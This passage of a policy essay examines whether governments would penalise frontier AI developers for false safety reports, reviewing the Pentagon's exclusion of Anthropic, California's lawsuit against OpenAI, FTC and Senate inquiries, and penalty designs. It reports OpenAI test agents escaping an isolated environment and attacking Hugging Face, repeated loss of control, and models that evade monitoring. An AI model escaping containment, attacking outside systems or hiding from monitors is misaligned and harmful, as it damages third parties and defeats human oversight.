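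Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation under one of them, which requires a risk that "an adversary" could engage in sabotage or subversion. Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith. Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

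On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the statute did not cover honest and open enforcement of restrictions. The restrictions on contractors therefore stayed in force despite Anthropic's victory in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

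The case weakens the claim that governments depend too heavily on each frontier developer to exclude it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace a supplier that was already on its classified networks. The exclusion also didn't put Anthropic out of business. Two months after the order, its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, a rate at which it would earn the value of the whole contract in about a day and a half. But some customers may have admired Anthropic's refusal, and a developer that filed a false safety report would be unlikely to get the same sympathy.

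The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is poor evidence that the government would punish dishonesty. Anthropic had said openly what it would not permit, and the Pentagon excluded it for that. If companies expect sanctions for disagreeing with officials, they may conclude that staying on good terms with officials protects them better than reporting accurately.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

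California's case is much closer to one about false reporting. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days.

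Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed the company at the end of September and sued it on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face.

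This is the most direct attempt so far to punish a frontier developer for false claims about safety, but Bonta still has to prove that the claims were false. OpenAI denies that it hid the problem. Its spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a difficulty that every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

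The complaint also raises a question about incomplete disclosure. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws on NBC News. The gap does not by itself prove that OpenAI filed a false report, since SB 53 requires developers to report only serious incidents. The gap would be much more damaging if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list.

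Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Saying little may be safer for a company under investigation than lying, because prosecutors can charge a deliberate lie as a separate crime. Bonta still sued OpenAI about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena.

He wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. He is also seeking court orders for monitoring and secure test environments, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the judge counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $2.5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million misled customers. It is uncertain which count a court would accept, but penalties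 for a false safety claim could be far higher under a general consumer law than under SB 53, which caps them at $1 million per violation.

California sued OpenAI despite having more to lose than any other state. It had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is the best evidence against the view that developers are too important to punish. However, it is not yet a penalty, and Bonta is asking for changes at OpenAI, not its closure.

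### The alleged breach of SB 53

Bonta cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on the front page of the complaint, but not SB 53. The complaint could still include an SB 53 claim, because breaking another law can count as unfair competition. Two months earlier, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

The group, the Midas Project, alleged at least three violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the evidence. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers.

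OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. The Midas Project, a watchdog, replied that the older policy did not cover loss of control. On the published evidence, The Midas Project has the better argument on this point, unless OpenAI assigned the tiers privately and its framework allowed it to keep them private.

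The allegation is that OpenAI broke a promise, not that it made a false statement. But if OpenAI did violate its framework, its statement of confidence might also count as misleading under SB 53, although the company could defend it as a reasonable reading made in good faith.

No separate enforcement action over the allegation had become public by mid-November. Two months is too short to prove that the state was unwilling to act, especially while it was preparing a larger case against the same company. But the main documents are public, so this alleged breach should be easier to investigate than a false account of a private test. If California never responds to the allegation, other developers could reasonably doubt that it will enforce their frameworks. Even three full fines would total only $3 million.

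### Why the intrusion has led to no criminal case

No criminal charge over the Hugging Face intrusion had become public by mid-November either. That is weak evidence of leniency, because the case would be hard to bring. Federal hacking law generally applies only to someone who breaks into a computer knowingly or intentionally. A company is normally guilty only if one of its employees committed a crime, and OpenAI said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. Prosecutors would probably have to prove that an employee knew the agents would attack outsiders, because careless testing would not normally be enough.

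A deliberately false report would be easier to prosecute, because a person writes or approves it. Prosecutors could look for an employee who knew the truth, as they did at Boeing. The lack of charges over the intrusion therefore gives a developer little reason to expect that it would avoid charges if it lied.

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has made the most use of criminal law. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that he expanded an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges. The investigation followed a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and investigators reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that Uthmeier has also proposed a law that would make companies criminally liable when their chatbots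 engage in crimes. The law would fill part of the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, but it does not address safety reports.

### Reluctance in Washington

The states have acted while the federal government has tried to limit their role. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI to replace differing state laws (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). A president cannot pre-empt state laws, or replace them with federal law, by executive order alone, so the plan depended mainly on Congress. California Attorney General Bonta counted three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

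The order did not stop states from passing AI laws or suing developers. The governors of New York and Illinois signed frontier AI legislation in 2026, and Florida, which has a Republican governor and attorney general, became the first state to sue OpenAI. But the prospect of pre-emption can weaken a state law even while it remains in force. If investigating a false report takes two years, the developer may hope that Congress will have replaced the law by then.

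On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The pledge was voluntary, and the meeting produced no movement toward new regulation, according to Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The pledge itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. But a company that broke the pledge while publicly claiming to keep it could still get into trouble with the FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

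The next day, news came out that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and it planned to seek testimony from their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An inquiry into marketing and safeguards could lead to a case about false safety claims.

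The FTC has two weaknesses as an enforcer. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and must instead obtain an order and then fine the company if it breaks that order. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. But he has argued that companies should be liable for what their AI tools do. Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI", but that the Justice Department and other agencies "will rein things in if we have to".

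Senators have also applied pressure. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless". *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026) reports that members of a Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demanding answers. Congress cannot fine the company for the breach, but deliberately lying to the FTC or to a committee's investigation could be a federal crime, while lying only to a state office normally would not be. These inquiries have therefore increased the number of statements for which a developer could be prosecuted.

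The European Commission had announced no fine on a provider of general-purpose AI models by October 2026. This is very weak evidence about its willingness to impose one, because its power to fine such companies was only two months old and the required procedure takes time. If a provider were proven to have given a false answer and the Commission still had not fined it by late 2027 or 2028, that would be much stronger evidence of reluctance.

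### Whether the developers are too important to punish

The best argument for leniency is competition with China, which the Trump administration cites to justify its light regulation of AI. If a penalty made a leading American developer miss a year of research, its Chinese rivals would have a year to catch up, and American courts could not stop them. Officials could add that pension funds and state budgets now depend on AI investment. A prosecutor might hear these arguments in private, as prosecutors heard warnings about HSBC's charter.

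These arguments are much weaker against a large fine, an outside monitor or the prosecution of a manager than against a penalty that would close a company or stop its work. They are also weaker for a false report than for most offences, because the government needs accurate information about its leading developers if it hopes to use their models to compete with China. A developer that hid a model's tendency to evade monitoring could harm a military that relied on the model.

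Events in 2026 suggest that being important does not protect a developer from lawsuits, or from exclusion by an angry customer as powerful as the Pentagon. State officials of both parties have sued OpenAI. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has rejected the idea of federal bailouts for AI companies, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. Public anger about AI gives elected officials a reason to sue developers, whereas the public had little interest in Andersen's rivals when KPMG negotiated its deferred prosecution agreement.

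It is less certain that an authority would end such a case with a painful penalty. None of the suits had produced a judgment by mid-November, and a company can often settle a civil case without admitting that it lied. A federal criminal conviction for a false safety report seems unlikely under the present administration, which prefers civil or administrative penalties for companies and spared Boeing a conviction in 2025. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the outcome could also depend on political favour. Developers have reason to expect investigations and lawsuits, but little reason yet to expect a severe penalty for a false report in particular.

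### Penalties that would leave the company open

A fine based on turnover grows with the company, whereas a fixed limit kept PG&E's criminal fine to $3 million. BNP Paribas survived paying nearly $9 billion, but VimpelCom's discount shows that authorities may settle for much less than the rules allow. The EU's formula also uses the previous year's turnover, so if a developer's revenue rises fivefold in a year, a fine of 3 percent is only 0.6 percent of its current turnover. An authority could reduce both problems by publishing a minimum fine in advance and basing it on recent revenue.

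Charges against individuals would put pressure on the people who decide what to report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. A similar rule for AI would require a senior person to sign each safety report. Such prosecutions can be hard to win, though, and juries acquitted both Boeing's former chief pilot and the three currency traders.

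If the certificate is signed "to the best of my knowledge", a head of safety can protect herself by never asking the test team about failures. If she must certify that she asked for the results and read the answer, she would be knowingly lying if she signed without doing so. That would be much simpler for prosecutors to prove, and junior staff would be less likely to take the blame for a decision made above them.

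Monitors could help mainly by making lies easier to detect. An outside expert with access to raw test results could compare them with the developer's next report. The benefit may be limited or temporary, since PG&E's monitor did not prevent the Camp Fire, and Gallo and colleagues found that violations rose after monitors left. Prosecutors let Boeing choose its own consultant, but a court or regulator should choose an AI developer's monitor and receive the monitor's findings directly.

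Limits on a single activity look more promising. The FAA and the OCC imposed caps on Boeing and TD Bank, and both companies stayed open. An AI regulator could stop a developer that had filed a false report from releasing new models until an outsider had checked them. The developer could keep selling its existing models, so its customers would have no urgent need to leave.

Such a limit would take away what the developer hoped to gain by lying. In the earlier example, a false report let a company avoid a month's delay that would have cost it $100 million. If each month of a ban on new releases also cost it $100 million, a six-month ban would deter the lie when the chance of punishment was more than 17 percent. A 12-month ban would deter it when the chance was just over 8 percent, close to the figure for the largest EU fine. The cost of the ban would rise as the developer's business grew.

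Florida asked for something similar in September, when Uthmeier sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A federal judge had just sent the state's lawsuit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and the request appeared to be still pending in mid-November. Uthmeier asked for this restriction before any court had found OpenAI liable. A judge should find it easier to impose one after a proven lie, particularly if a statute allowed it. The American frontier AI acts contain no such penalty, but the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market.

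All of these penalties would work better if the agencies agreed on the consequences before announcing a case, as they did for the banks that pleaded guilty after 2014 but not for Andersen. For a private AI developer, prosecutors would need to consult the SEC about the ban on private share sales, and consult the Pentagon and other agencies about their contracts with the developer. They should also ask how long business customers would need to switch. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, three times as long as the SEC generally gave Andersen's clients to replace unaudited accounts.

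The agreement should also specify which consequences will remain, so that waivers do not leave a fine as the only penalty. Regulators could let a convicted developer keep raising money and serving its current customers but bar it from releasing a new model until an independent evaluator had confirmed its test results.
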